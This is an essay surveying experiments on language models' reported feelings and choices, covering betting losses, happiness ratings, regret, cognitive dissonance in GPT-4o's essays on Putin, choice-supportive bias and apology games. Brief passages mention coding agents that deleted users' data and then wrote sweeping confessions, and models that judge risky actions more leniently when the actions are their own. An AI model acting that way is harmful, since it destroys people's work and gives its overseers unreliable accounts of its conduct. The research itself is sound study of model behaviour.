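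More capable models can still lose everything. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 bet on a full season of English Premier League football, using real past odds. Every model lost money on average over five attempts, and several went bankrupt at least once. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. The task doesn't isolate loss chasing, because the models had to place at least one bet on every match day and the bookmakers' odds were against them. But the models could bet as little as a penny, so one that noticed it was losing could have kept nearly all of its remaining money.

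## Reported happiness after wins and losses

Psychologists who study reactions to losing often ask people how they feel. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, asked four OpenAI models to rate their happiness during a gambling game and compared the answers with those of 747 people. Both the models and the people gave higher ratings after gains than after losses. The comparison doesn't test for regret because the analysis leaves out what the player turned down.

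### The game and the happiness equation

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all old models by late 2026, each played 30 separate sessions of a gambling game. Each session started with 500 points and lasted 90 rounds. In each round, the model chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results, then learned what it had won or lost. Every two or three rounds, it answered "How happy are you right now?" with a number from 0 to 100.

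The human ratings came from an online experiment in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*. The players were 21 years old on average and earned a bonus that depended on their results. They played in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so a chatbot is unlikely to have written any of their answers.

The researchers fitted the same equation to the ratings of models and people. In words, happiness is a baseline plus the effects of the sure amounts a player took, the average value of the gambles the player chose, and the surprise when those gambles paid more or less than average. Recent rounds count most. In symbols:

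Happiness(t) = β₀ + β₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + β₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + β₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all rounds j from the first to the current one, t.

- β₀ is the baseline mood.
- CRⱼ (certain reward) is the sure amount the player took in round j, or 0 if the player gambled.
- EVⱼ (expected value) is the average of the chosen gamble's two possible results, or 0 if the player took the sure amount.
- RPEⱼ (reward prediction error) is the surprise, meaning the gamble's result minus its expected value.
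- β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the weights of these three effects.
- γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how long a round goes on affecting the rating.

For example, if a player wins a gamble with an even chance of 70 or nothing, the expected value is 35 and the surprise is +35. The two always add up to the result, so if only the result mattered, their weights, β₂ and β₃, would be equal. In people, surprise usually counts for more. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) gives weights of 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for surprise, taken from an earlier human experiment.

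### How the models compared with people

None of the four models differed significantly from people in how strongly surprise affected its ratings, but this is limited evidence that they resemble people. The effect of sure amounts fell by 1.6 standard deviations from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, yet neither model differed significantly from people on that measure. People probably vary so much that a comparison with 30 sessions of a model can miss large differences.

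GPT-4o's ratings may have followed the points it won, regardless of what it could have expected to win. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler equation that uses only a gamble's payoff, without splitting it into expected value and surprise. They scored both equations on how closely they fit the ratings, with a penalty for extra parameters. The full equation scored better for people and for the other three models, but the simpler one scored very slightly better for GPT-4o.

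All four models had a higher baseline mood than people. The human baseline was higher in people who were happier before the game and lower in those with more symptoms of depression, so it partly reflects players' state before the game. A model starts each session with only its training and the prompt, so its baseline is more like a default answer to the question about happiness.

Past results also affected the newer models for longer. The paper calls γ "decay", but a higher value means that the effect of a result fades more slowly. With a γ of 0.5, a result from three rounds ago counts an eighth as much as the latest one, and with 0.9 it counts nearly three-quarters as much. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had values similar to people's, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had significantly higher values.

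The researchers suggest that newer models take more of their history into account, but a model could produce the same pattern by adjusting its own previous rating. The equation is equivalent to taking the previous level of happiness, moving it part of the way back to the baseline, and adjusting it for the latest result. A model that starts from the last rating in its context window and changes it by a few points will therefore have a high γ, even if it uses no information about earlier wins and losses. Researchers could test for this by deleting the old ratings from the transcript but leaving the results.

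### Why surprise is not regret

Suppose a player turns down a sure amount for a gamble that pays +40 or −20 with equal probability, and the gamble loses. The gamble's expected value was (40 − 20) / 2 = 10, so the surprise is −20 − 10 = −30, whatever the sure amount was.

Regret depends on the sure amount the player turned down. A player who gambled and lost 20 points would have been 50 points better off taking a sure 30, but only 25 points better off taking a sure 5. *The role of anticipated regret in choosing for others* calculates regret this way, as the difference between two options, and disappointment as the difference between the chosen gamble's two possible results.

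| | Refused a sure 30 | Refused a sure 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise (result minus expected value) | −30 | −30 |
| Disappointment (the gamble's other result minus the actual one) | 60 | 60 |
| Regret (refused amount minus result) | 50 | 25 |

The happiness equation predicts the same rating in both columns because it doesn't include the refused amount. When a gamble's two results are equally likely, disappointment after a loss is always twice the surprise. The weight on surprise is therefore a good measure of disappointment, but it can't distinguish a player who regrets the choice from one who had bad luck.

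The example is hypothetical, because the sure amount in the actual game was always 0 when a gamble could either win or lose points. But two of the game's rounds work the same way. Both offered a gamble on 126 points or nothing, one against a sure 35 points and the other against a sure 45. A player who took and lost both gambles would have a surprise of −63 each time, but a regret of 35 in the first round and 45 in the second.

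One pair of rounds is too little evidence. Researchers could add the sure amount a player refused to the equation and refit it to all the ratings. This wouldn't require a new experiment, because players who gamble always know what the sure option would have paid. The same method couldn't be used to study regret over playing safe, because the game didn't show players how a gamble they had refused would have turned out.

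### Revealing what the other option paid

Human studies of regret often solve that problem by showing people what the rejected option would have paid, as in the wheel-of-fortune task described earlier. In *Different Attentional Patterns for Regret and Disappointment* (Bault, Wydoodt and Coricelli, 2016), 20 adults chose between pairs of lotteries with prizes and losses of 5 or 20 euros. They saw only the chosen lottery's result in 40 rounds and both lotteries' results in the other 40. After each round they rated how they felt about the outcome of their choice, from −50 to +50.

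The average rating was −17.35 when players saw only that their own lottery could have paid more, and −21.40 when they saw that the other lottery had paid more. These averages may combine different amounts of money, so the researchers also compared rounds in which players won or lost the same sum. Players still felt worse about missing out on 20 euros when the money was in the lottery they had rejected.

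When players could see both results, each extra euro they received raised their happiness rating by 1.39 points, and each extra euro in the rejected lottery lowered it by 0.52. A player who had just lost 5 euros would therefore give a rating about 21 points lower if the other lottery had won 20 euros than if it had lost 20. Each extra euro in the prize they had missed in their own lottery lowered the rating by only 0.18 points. Consistent with this, eye-tracking showed that players looked at the rejected lottery's result in 78% of rounds and at their own lottery's missed prize in 45%.

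*Disappointment and regret enhance corrugator reactivity in a gambling task* also found that people gave higher ratings when their own result was better, and lower ratings when the result they missed was better. The missed result affected ratings more after a moderate loss than after a win. A model that reacts to missed results as people do should show the same difference.

An even simpler game would be easy to give to a model as text. Liu (2024), in *The asymmetric impact of decision-making confidence on regret and relief*, had 98 students play 100 rounds of a game with two cards numbered from 0 to 9. Players see the first card and can either keep its value as their score or add the second card, but a total above 9 scores nothing. They see the second card either way, so they always learn what the other choice would have scored.

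Players rated their feelings from −50 (extremely regretful) to +50 (extremely relieved). Their rating fell by 5.4 for each extra point they missed, but rose by only 0.9 for each extra point they saved when they had chosen well. They also felt more regret when a bad result came from taking the second card than from leaving it.

In this game, a player can also reasonably regret a correct choice. A player with a 4 should keep it, because adding the second card yields only 3.9 points on average. If the second card then turns out to be a 5, the player has missed a perfect 9 despite choosing correctly. Some research on models' internal activity instead uses "regret" to mean admitting an error.

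No study seems to have shown a language model what its rejected option would have paid and then asked how it felt. The closest work is about people's emotions. In one story in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), Kelvin and Brenda have been dating and must each decide whether to commit or disappear. The model is told how Kelvin felt when both decisions were revealed and must infer, for example, whether he thought he was mainly responsible.

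A study of the model's own regret would also need the control described earlier, in which someone else makes the choice. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* includes this control in people, who rated their happiness after the results of either their own choice or a partner's.

### Feelings after punishing someone

Results in the gambling studies depend on luck, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, asked models and people how they felt after decisions whose results were certain. One player divided 30 points between himself and another. An observer with 10 points of his own could accept the division or give up between 0 and 9 points to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. A model or a person played the observer for 60 rounds and rated how good or bad they felt after each decision, from −100 to +100.

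The researchers measured how the decision changed the reported feeling by subtracting an earlier rating from the same round. People reported a more positive change after punishing than after accepting, and so did three of the four models. The improvement after punishing was about 51 points larger in DeepSeek-R1 than in people, 24 points larger in o3-mini and 18 points larger in DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5 was the exception, and its change was about 31 points less positive than people's.

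The rounds may not be comparable, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the models enjoyed punishing more than people did. The models punished nearly every unfair division, so most of the divisions they accepted must have been fair, which gave them little to feel better about. People accepted many more unfair divisions. The published analysis compares punishing with accepting but does not appear to adjust for how fair the division was. A better test would assign the decision to punish or accept at random and then ask the model how it felt, though the model would then not be making the choice itself.

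Wu and colleagues also had the models role-play the human participants. They gave each of the 1,017 copies of a model one participant's age, gender and questionnaire scores, including scores for depression and sensitivity to injustice. When they removed these descriptions, the models' answers resembled people's less closely, so some of the similarity comes from telling the model whom to imitate.

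An observer who gives up 9 of his 10 points to punish a slightly unfair division might well regret it. The researchers mention this possibility, but their main results don't show whether ratings after punishing fell when punishment required more points. They have published their data, so others could check.

### What a happiness rating can show

A model's ratings can show that it responds to results in a regular way. They are a much less reliable measure of how good or bad a particular result is for the model, because they depend on what else is in the prompt.

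In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. The wins and losses were hypothetical and did not result from any choice by the models.

When each amount came in a separate prompt, even tiny sums often received extreme ratings, and most models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash gave large gains about +50 and large losses only about −25, whereas people doing the same task rate the two about equally strongly. When the researchers showed two of the models all the amounts at once, the models' ratings became almost proportional to the money, and the bias towards gains disappeared in one model and reversed slightly in the other. When the models could see their own earlier ratings, as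 in an ordinary conversation, the results fell in between and varied a lot from one run to the next.

The bias towards gains might help to explain the high baseline moods in the gambling game. The bias may come from the training that makes chatbots agreeable, or from human writing, where Marks and Vollberg point out that positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. They also found the bias in a model without that training, but this was a single model that answered slightly different prompts, so both causes remain possible.

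If ratings measured something that guides a model's behaviour, they should help predict its choices. Marks and Vollberg tested this and found that a model's own ratings did not reliably explain its choices better than the amounts of money did. The gambling game provides similar evidence. When choosing, GPT-3.5 weighted losses 2.7 times as heavily as gains and GPT-4.1 only 0.57 times as heavily, but the effect of surprise on the ratings did not decline in the same way from older to newer models.

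The rating also cannot show that the model feels anything, as Marks and Vollberg point out. Human ratings are only reports too, but researchers can compare them with a person's body and history outside the game. Bault and colleagues, for instance, could check players' ratings against where the players looked.

A simple experiment could test how much a model's happiness rating depends on its being the player. Researchers could give the transcript of a finished game to a fresh copy of the same model, describe the player as a stranger, and ask how happy that stranger is after each round. If the two sets of ratings matched, an onlooker could have worked out everything in the first model's answers from the score.

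## Changing an opinion to fit a choice already made

Experiments on opinions come closer to testing whether a model's answers depend on its having made the choice itself, which happiness ratings from gambling games don't show. Researchers can vary whether the model seemed to have a choice, who wrote the text it reacts to, and whether it can see its earlier answer. The best-known experiment copies a design from social psychology in which people argue against their own view and then move towards the position they argued for.

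### Why people come to agree with their own arguments

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel an unpleasant tension, called cognitive dissonance, when their actions conflict with their beliefs. They can relieve it by changing the belief. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* explains that Festinger measured the tension by weighing conflicting thoughts against consistent ones, with important thoughts counting for more. If someone who objects to the meat industry eats pork chops at a family dinner, the objection conflicts with eating the meat, while the pleasant evening is a reason to feel fine about it. If the objection outweighs the pleasure, one way to relieve the tension is to object less strongly to the meat industry.

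Two years later, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a very dull task had been fun. When asked afterward, those paid $1 rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On Festinger's account, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people who had lied for $1 needed another explanation and decided that the task hadn't been so bad.

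Later researchers mostly varied how much choice people felt they had, instead of how much they were paid. For example, students might write an essay arguing for higher tuition fees, which they oppose. The experimenter reminds some students that taking part is voluntary and simply tells the others to write. If Festinger was right, students who feel they chose to write the essay should shift their opinions further towards its position, because the others can explain their essay by the instruction.

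Daryl Bem's self-perception theory predicts the same result without assuming any tension. Bem argued that people work out their own attitudes partly from what they see themselves do, much as an onlooker would. A student who volunteers to defend higher fees may conclude that he isn't strongly against them, but he can't infer his views from following an order. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, researchers eventually accepted both theories, applying self-perception to people whose attitudes are vague and dissonance to people whose actions plainly contradict a belief.

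Bem's theory is easier to apply to a language model because it requires a record of past behaviour rather than discomfort, and a model has such a record in its context window.

### Doubts about the effect of choice in people

The human finding that researchers hoped to see in a model is itself in doubt. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the essay experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It was based on a 1983 study of a campus alcohol ban that had only ten students in each group and an effect size of 2.40, far above the typical effect of 0.81 or 0.51 reported in summaries of the whole literature.

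In the new study, one group wrote an essay against their own view after being reminded that they were free to refuse, a second group was told to write one, and a third freely wrote a neutral essay. The first two groups' attitudes did not differ significantly afterwards, but the attitudes of people who had argued against their view did differ from those of people who had written the neutral essay. So writing the essay seems to matter, but there was no sign of the well-known extra effect of choosing to write it.

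Researchers still disagree about this result. Some critics called for broader methods, and *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* draws on evidence from outside the laboratory, such as studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers (2024) replied to commentators on behalf of the replication team, pointing to small samples and a lack of open data practices across the field. Theorists already disagreed about which conditions are necessary for dissonance, and *Vicarious Dissonance* lists personal responsibility among the disputed ones.

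It is also possible that politely reminding people they may refuse makes little difference to how free they feel. Students given an instruction in a psychology laboratory usually know they can leave, and those told they may refuse can still feel pressed to agree. In either case, a model that changes its opinion more after a free choice would fit the textbook account better than it fits the results from the largest group of people tested so far.

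### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues gave the essay task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is old by late 2026. For the main study, they held 900 separate conversations, 150 in each of six groups, on the ChatGPT website with its memory feature switched off.

In each conversation GPT-4o wrote an essay of about 600 words arguing that Vladimir Putin was a good leader or a bad one or, in the control groups, describing the normal distribution. Half of the prompts about Putin said the model could "freely choose" which side to take, but added that the researchers already had enough essays of one kind and needed the other. The rest assigned a side and ended with an insistence that the model take it.

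The researchers then told the model it would do an unrelated task and asked for its true perceptions of Putin, based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. The model rated his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision, each from 1 to 7. To keep one rating from influencing another, the researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, which would be impossible with a person.

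They combined the four ratings into one score with an average of 0, where one unit is the standard deviation across all conversations.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Apparently chose to write it |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

GPT-4o rated Putin higher after writing an essay praising him and lower after writing one criticising him, whether or not it was given a choice of essay. The gap was about a third wider when it had a choice. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that, after an apparently free choice, the model rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher if it had written the positive essay than if it had written the negative one, and his effect on Russia two points higher.

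Lehr, who co-led the research, told PsyPost that he had expected only the first result. He said the team almost left the choice condition out of its early pilots because it seemed too far-fetched (Dolan, 2025, *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*).

The researchers checked whether the model had simply written better essays when it had a choice. They asked another model, Claude 3.5, to rate all 600 essays about Putin. Claude refused to call the positive ones persuasive, so they asked how satisfying each argument would be to someone who already agreed with it. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the extra effect of choice only from 0.56 to 0.53. The negative essays written by choice were slightly milder than those written to order, yet the tested model rated Putin more harshly after writing them.

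The effect sizes, 3.2 without a choice and 4.2 with one, are very large by human standards. As with o4-mini's investments, this is partly because a model's answers vary so little between runs.

The essays may not have contradicted any opinion the model held. In an early pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership at almost exactly 4, "neither good nor bad", after writing about the normal distribution. When an attitude is this vague, psychologists expect self-perception rather than dissonance. The two essays also moved the ratings about equally far in opposite directions, although a model with a real opinion of Putin would have contradicted that opinion in only one of them.

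### Other leaders and other wordings

According to Harvard, repeats with China's Xi Jinping and Egypt's Abdel Fattah el-Sisi confirmed the result. The pilot results in Lehr and colleagues' preprint are less consistent. The first test with Xi, which had 20 conversations in each group, found the usual shift after the essay but no significant effect of choice.

The researchers then strengthened the procedure by asking GPT-4o, after it wrote the essay, to confirm that it had freely chosen to write it or, in the other condition, that it had not. With this change, choice made a significant difference to the ratings of Xi after both positive and negative essays. For el-Sisi, the difference was significant only after positive essays, when the average rating was 5.00 with a choice and 4.27 without.

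In the Xi pilot without the added question, the gap between positive and negative essays was 2.35 points when the model had a choice and 2.18 when it did not. In the pilot with the question, the gaps were 1.95 and 1.03. The difference came from reminding the model that it had been under orders, which cut the shift by about half. Reminding it of its free choice did not strengthen the shift. The samples are small and the wording of the rating question also changed slightly, but this looks more like discounting an essay that somebody else demanded than growing attachment to a chosen position.

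In two pilots with a question about Putin's leadership style, Lehr and colleagues found no clear sign that choice mattered, even though the essays changed the ratings a great deal. They could not explain why the results for this question differed from those for the others.

### Whether it matters who wrote the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that any text in a model's context window can influence what it writes next, so a page of praise for Putin makes further praise more likely, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first and simpler of the original studies three times. In each repeat, either the model wrote the essay or the user's message supplied one. The first repeat used the chat website, the second used OpenAI's programming interface, and the third used a single block of text that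 labelled the essay as the model's or the user's.

The ratings moved toward the essay's position every time, even when the model had written none of the essay. Cognitive dissonance can't explain the shift in those cases, because a person who reads somebody else's essay has done nothing that needs justifying and has at most been persuaded.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and had said plainly that the results are not a sign of sentience. They also presented new data that they said invalidate the critics' claim about the evidence.

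Each side is right about a different part of the result. The larger part, about three-quarters of the gap between positive and negative essays (1.76 out of 2.32), is a shift that occurs even when the model is ordered to write the essay. Ordinary influence from earlier text explains this shift well, and experiments by Cummins and colleagues directly support that explanation. Lehr and colleagues had also suggested it, because they thought a shift without any choice was unusual in people, though the 39-laboratory study makes such a shift look less unusual.

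The remaining quarter depends on choice, which the critics' three experiments did not vary. The critics reply in general terms that "the context window is a fact, not a rival hypothesis," and that models often respond to small changes of wording for no reason that makes sense to people. That is true, but it could explain any result. An arbitrary quirk of wording would also be unlikely to raise ratings after praise and lower them after criticism, as a sense of choice is supposed to do in people.

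Still, GPT-4o could show the effect of choice without "some functional analog to the human sense of self", as Lehr and colleagues put it. Besides removing the choice, one prompt ended with "I insist", which marks the essay as the user's wish. Someone guessing the writer's real opinion from the two transcripts would reasonably give less weight to the essay written under orders. If GPT-4o's ratings reflect the same kind of inference, they would show the same effect of choice. This explanation is close to Bem's theory, with the model inferring an opinion from its own transcript.

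An experiment could separate these explanations by varying both who writes the essay and whether the writer chooses freely. The model would read essays that a stranger had written either freely or under instruction, and researchers would compare its ratings with those it gives after writing the essays itself. If the stranger's freedom widened the gap as much as the model's own did, the effect would not depend on the model's own choice.

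### Agents built to have dissonance

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) wrote theories of attitude change into simulated people. They used Gemma 2, an open Google model, to play characters with personalities and invented memories. A separate game master ran each experiment and determined what happened after every action.

The "Festinger" character went through a fixed series of steps before acting. It summarised its situation, listed some attitudes and beliefs, and looked for contradictions among them. If it found an important one, it noted that it felt discomfort, proposed three ways to resolve the contradiction, and stored the most plausible one in its memory as a thought. A second character, based on the psychologist Elliot Aronson's version of the theory, did the same only when the contradiction threatened its view of itself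 as moral or competent. The "Bem" character asked itself three questions about its own behaviour instead of looking for contradictions. A fourth character had no such steps.

Each character took part in versions of three classic experiments. In the first, the dull task, a character named Priya turned 48 pegs for half an hour and was then offered $5 to tell the next person that she had enjoyed it. In the second, characters rated items before and after choosing between them. The third was a 1975 experiment on people who expected to have to eat a worm. All three theory-based characters changed their attitudes much as the original participants had, but the plain character never did.

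This is weak evidence about how models react to their own choices. A character that must search for contradictions and resolve them will often change an attitude, because that is one of the permitted solutions. All three theories reproduced the classic results, so the simulations can't show which one is right about people.

To get these results, the team adjusted the scenes by hand until the expected behaviour appeared reliably. In early versions, every character waited in a café before the experiment. The busy public place clashed with some characters' personalities and produced unplanned dissonance, which upset some of the simulations. The team fixed this by letting each character start somewhere that suited it. Matyas and colleagues treat such adjustments as findings about conditions that the original theories left unstated. The adjustments also mean that the team was partly aiming for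 the match with human results.

The plain character's opinion did not change, while GPT-4o's ratings shifted a lot, but the two results are hard to compare. Priya tells one short lie in a story, whereas GPT-4o had 600 words of argument about Putin in its context window when it gave its ratings.

### Favouring an option because it was chosen

People also tend to remember or rate an option more favourably because they chose it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested for this bias in two ways in their 2025 AAAI paper, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*.

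The first was a memory task with 17 models, adapted from a 2007 experiment with people. Each model chose between two options in each of five pairs. Every option had ten features, such as very comfortable seats or an unidentified rattling sound. Later in the same conversation, the model saw a list of old and new features and had to say which option each belonged to. Most of the models placed good features more accurately when they belonged to the chosen option.

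The results for bad features varied more. OpenAI's models tended to assign bad features to the chosen option too, which would not help defend the choice. Smaller models generally showed more bias than larger ones from the same family, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

A person who makes such mistakes has forgotten something, but the models still had the complete list of features in the context window and failed to use it. The same pattern of answers may therefore have a different cause in models and in people. Models that are better at looking things up in a long conversation could lose the bias in this task and still have it elsewhere.

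For this reason, Zhuang and colleagues designed a second task that didn't rely on memory and gave it to 19 models. One agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features assigned at random. A second agent read about both candidates and the decision, then explained what the neutral features implied. GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral features favourably or neutrally, and all of them described the rejected candidate's unfavourably.

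A group of 284 people, most of them with a university degree or studying for one, did a similar task. Their explanations had an average score of 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one. One participant justified a neutral feature of the candidate he chose by saying that results matter more than process, and a feature of the rejected candidate by appealing to a different principle. The researchers did not see any agent use personal values in this way.

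Many models showed a smaller gap than people did, and Zhuang and colleagues conclude from this that some agents are better evaluators. But the people were defending their own decisions, while the evaluating agent had only read about another agent's decision. People might also have been fairer if they had judged a stranger's choice.

The comparison also has the flaw that Chen and Risen found in experiments on human choices, because whatever attracted the first agent to a candidate might sway the second too. A control group of agents that explained the same features without hearing about a decision would show how much of the gap comes from the choice.

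A small change of wording avoids this problem. When the prompt described the candidate as "chosen by you" instead of "chosen", the average for the chosen candidate rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and the average for the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3. The gap between them grew from 3.9 to 5.8, compared with about 4.3 for humans. The evaluating agent had not made the decision in either case, so the wording alone widened the gap.

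### Hiding a model's answer from it

The cleanest evidence comes from asking a model the same question again after deleting its first answer. This can't be done with people, who can't forget an answer on request. A person who sticks to her answer may do so because she remembers committing to it, or because the same knowledge leads her to it again. Deleting the model's answer removes the first explanation but not the second, since everything the model learned in training stays the same.

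Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They measured confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to its possible answers, adjusted to match how often it was right.

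In the second round, the model received the question again and could change its answer. The prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also reported advice from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This adviser was fictional, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

The two versions differ only in whether the model can see its first choice. Both use the same questions and include that choice, so any preference behind it is present in both and cancels out.

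The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer.

| | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice together | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| The adviser disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| No advice | about 12% (estimate) | 0% |
| Invented cities, with all the facts in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Model told that another model gave the first answer | 31.3% | 33.2% |

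The estimate follows from the other averages, given that the model almost never changed a hidden answer when the adviser agreed with it. Without advice, then, the model changed a hidden answer about one time in eight, just through random variation and small changes in the prompt, but never changed an answer it could see. Seeing its answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the model had learned nothing new about the city. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

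The model usually reread the question rather than just copying the letter it saw. The researchers tested this by asking which of two numbers is even and showing the model a wrong answer as if it were its own. It rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its genuine answers only 8.8% of the time. The effect also remained in the test with invented cities, where the prompt contained all the relevant facts, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training.

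The last row of the table matters most for the question of own choice. When the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size, seeing that answer no longer made the model less likely to change its answer. The effect depended on labelling the first answer as the model's own, much as the effect in the rating task depended on the label "chosen by you".

This seems to conflict with Cummins and colleagues, who found that an essay changed a model's ratings regardless of who had written it. The results probably differ because the texts did. An essay about Putin contains arguments and a tone that can influence any reader, whereas "My answer is b" conveys only that somebody chose b, so it matters a good deal who that was. A model can be influenced by any text and also give extra weight to its own commitments.

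Kumaran and colleagues call the effect an irrational bias. It might also be a habit that is sensible in other situations. It is often wise for people to trust an earlier answer, because it can reflect reasons they have since forgotten. The same may be true of a model late in a long task. In this experiment, however, the model still had access to everything it had used the first time, so its earlier answer should have added very little information.

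The bias did not make the models stubborn in general. They gave far too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By the rules of probability, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%,

so it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would bring it down to about 37%, and the model would switch. Advice that is right only half the time is worthless in a question with two options, yet the model still switched about half the time when its initial confidence was as high as 77%. Agreement, by contrast, had close to the right effect. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may make models too ready to give way.

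Researchers have also found that models judge a risky action more leniently when it appears as their own.

### None of these choices did any harm

In these experiments, GPT-4o wrote an essay for a made-up purpose and Gemma picked a latitude. Neither choice hurt anyone, and nobody told the models otherwise, so the results concern consistency with an earlier answer. They don't show how a model reacts when it has harm to feel guilty about or excuse. Staw proposed that people put more money into their failed investments to justify themselves. That kind of self-justification starts from bad news about a choice, and the only bad news here was an adviser's disagreement.

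The two tendencies that Kumaran and colleagues measured would have opposite effects after a harmful choice. If a model's input showed that the action was its own, the model might defend the action or play down the damage. But a report of the damage would also be strong evidence against the choice, and models overreact to such evidence. The coding agents that wrote sweeping confessions after their users complained seem to fit the second tendency better, although the confessions could have several other explanations.

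The model's choice also wasn't final. The latitude prompts told it that it could change its answer, and it faced no penalty for doing so. People in Gilbert and Ebert's studies came to like a print or poster more when they couldn't swap it, so a model that can revise its choice may not be the right one to compare with them.

The hidden-answer method would also work for harmful choices. An agent in a test environment could choose which of two folders to delete, then learn that the folder held the only copy of someone's records. Researchers would ask it how serious the loss was and whether the decision had been reasonable. Some copies of the agent would see that they had made the decision, some would read that another agent had made it, and the rest would not be told who had. If the first group described the loss as less serious than the other groups did, that would be self-justification of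 the kind psychologists look for in people.

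## Apology, compensation and what the model does next

Guilt tends to prompt people to make amends. Coding agents that deleted their users' data often apologised, but they rarely faced a later choice that could be compared with the apology. A simple game can give a model such a choice.

### Why people doubt cheap apologies

Saying sorry takes almost no effort, so someone who plans to repeat the offence can say it as easily as someone who regrets it. Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?*, found that people thought an apology more sincere when the person apologising gave up more to make it. The sacrifice can be something other than a payment to the victim, such as cancelling an important meeting to apologise as soon as possible, an example from *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?* by Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues.

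People can believe an apology without forgiving the offence. Ohtsubo and Higuchi varied the cost of an apology and whether the harm was accidental, ambiguous or malicious. They found that cost was more closely linked to how sincere the apology seemed than to forgiveness (*Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*).

An apology can also harm the person who makes it, because it admits the charge. *Promises and Lies* (2014) describes an experiment in which people watched an interview with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. Viewers trusted her more if she apologised when the charge was incompetence, but more if she denied it when the charge was dishonesty.

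The human experiments closest to the ones with models used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain at the other's expense. In *Once bitten*, Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan studied players after one had broken off cooperation. According to *Promises and Lies*, both apologies and offers of penance helped restore cooperation. In *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002) then examined explanations alongside more tangible amends, because earlier research suggested that genuine forgiveness may require more than words.

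A language model gives up even less than a person does by apologizing. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock says of a chatbot in Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* that "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry." What a model gives up to make amends, and what it does next, should therefore be more informative than its apology.

### How the apology game works

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each against a copy of itself. Each player chose Option A (defect) or Option B (cooperate) and then received penalty points, so lower scores were better.

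| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 each | Player 10, partner 0 |
| Player defects | Player 0, partner 10 | 6 each |

Defecting always lowers a player's penalty, from 2 points to 0 if the partner cooperates and from 10 to 6 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, they each get 6 points, instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. In two other versions, players each received 8 points if both defected, and in one of these they each received 5 if both cooperated.

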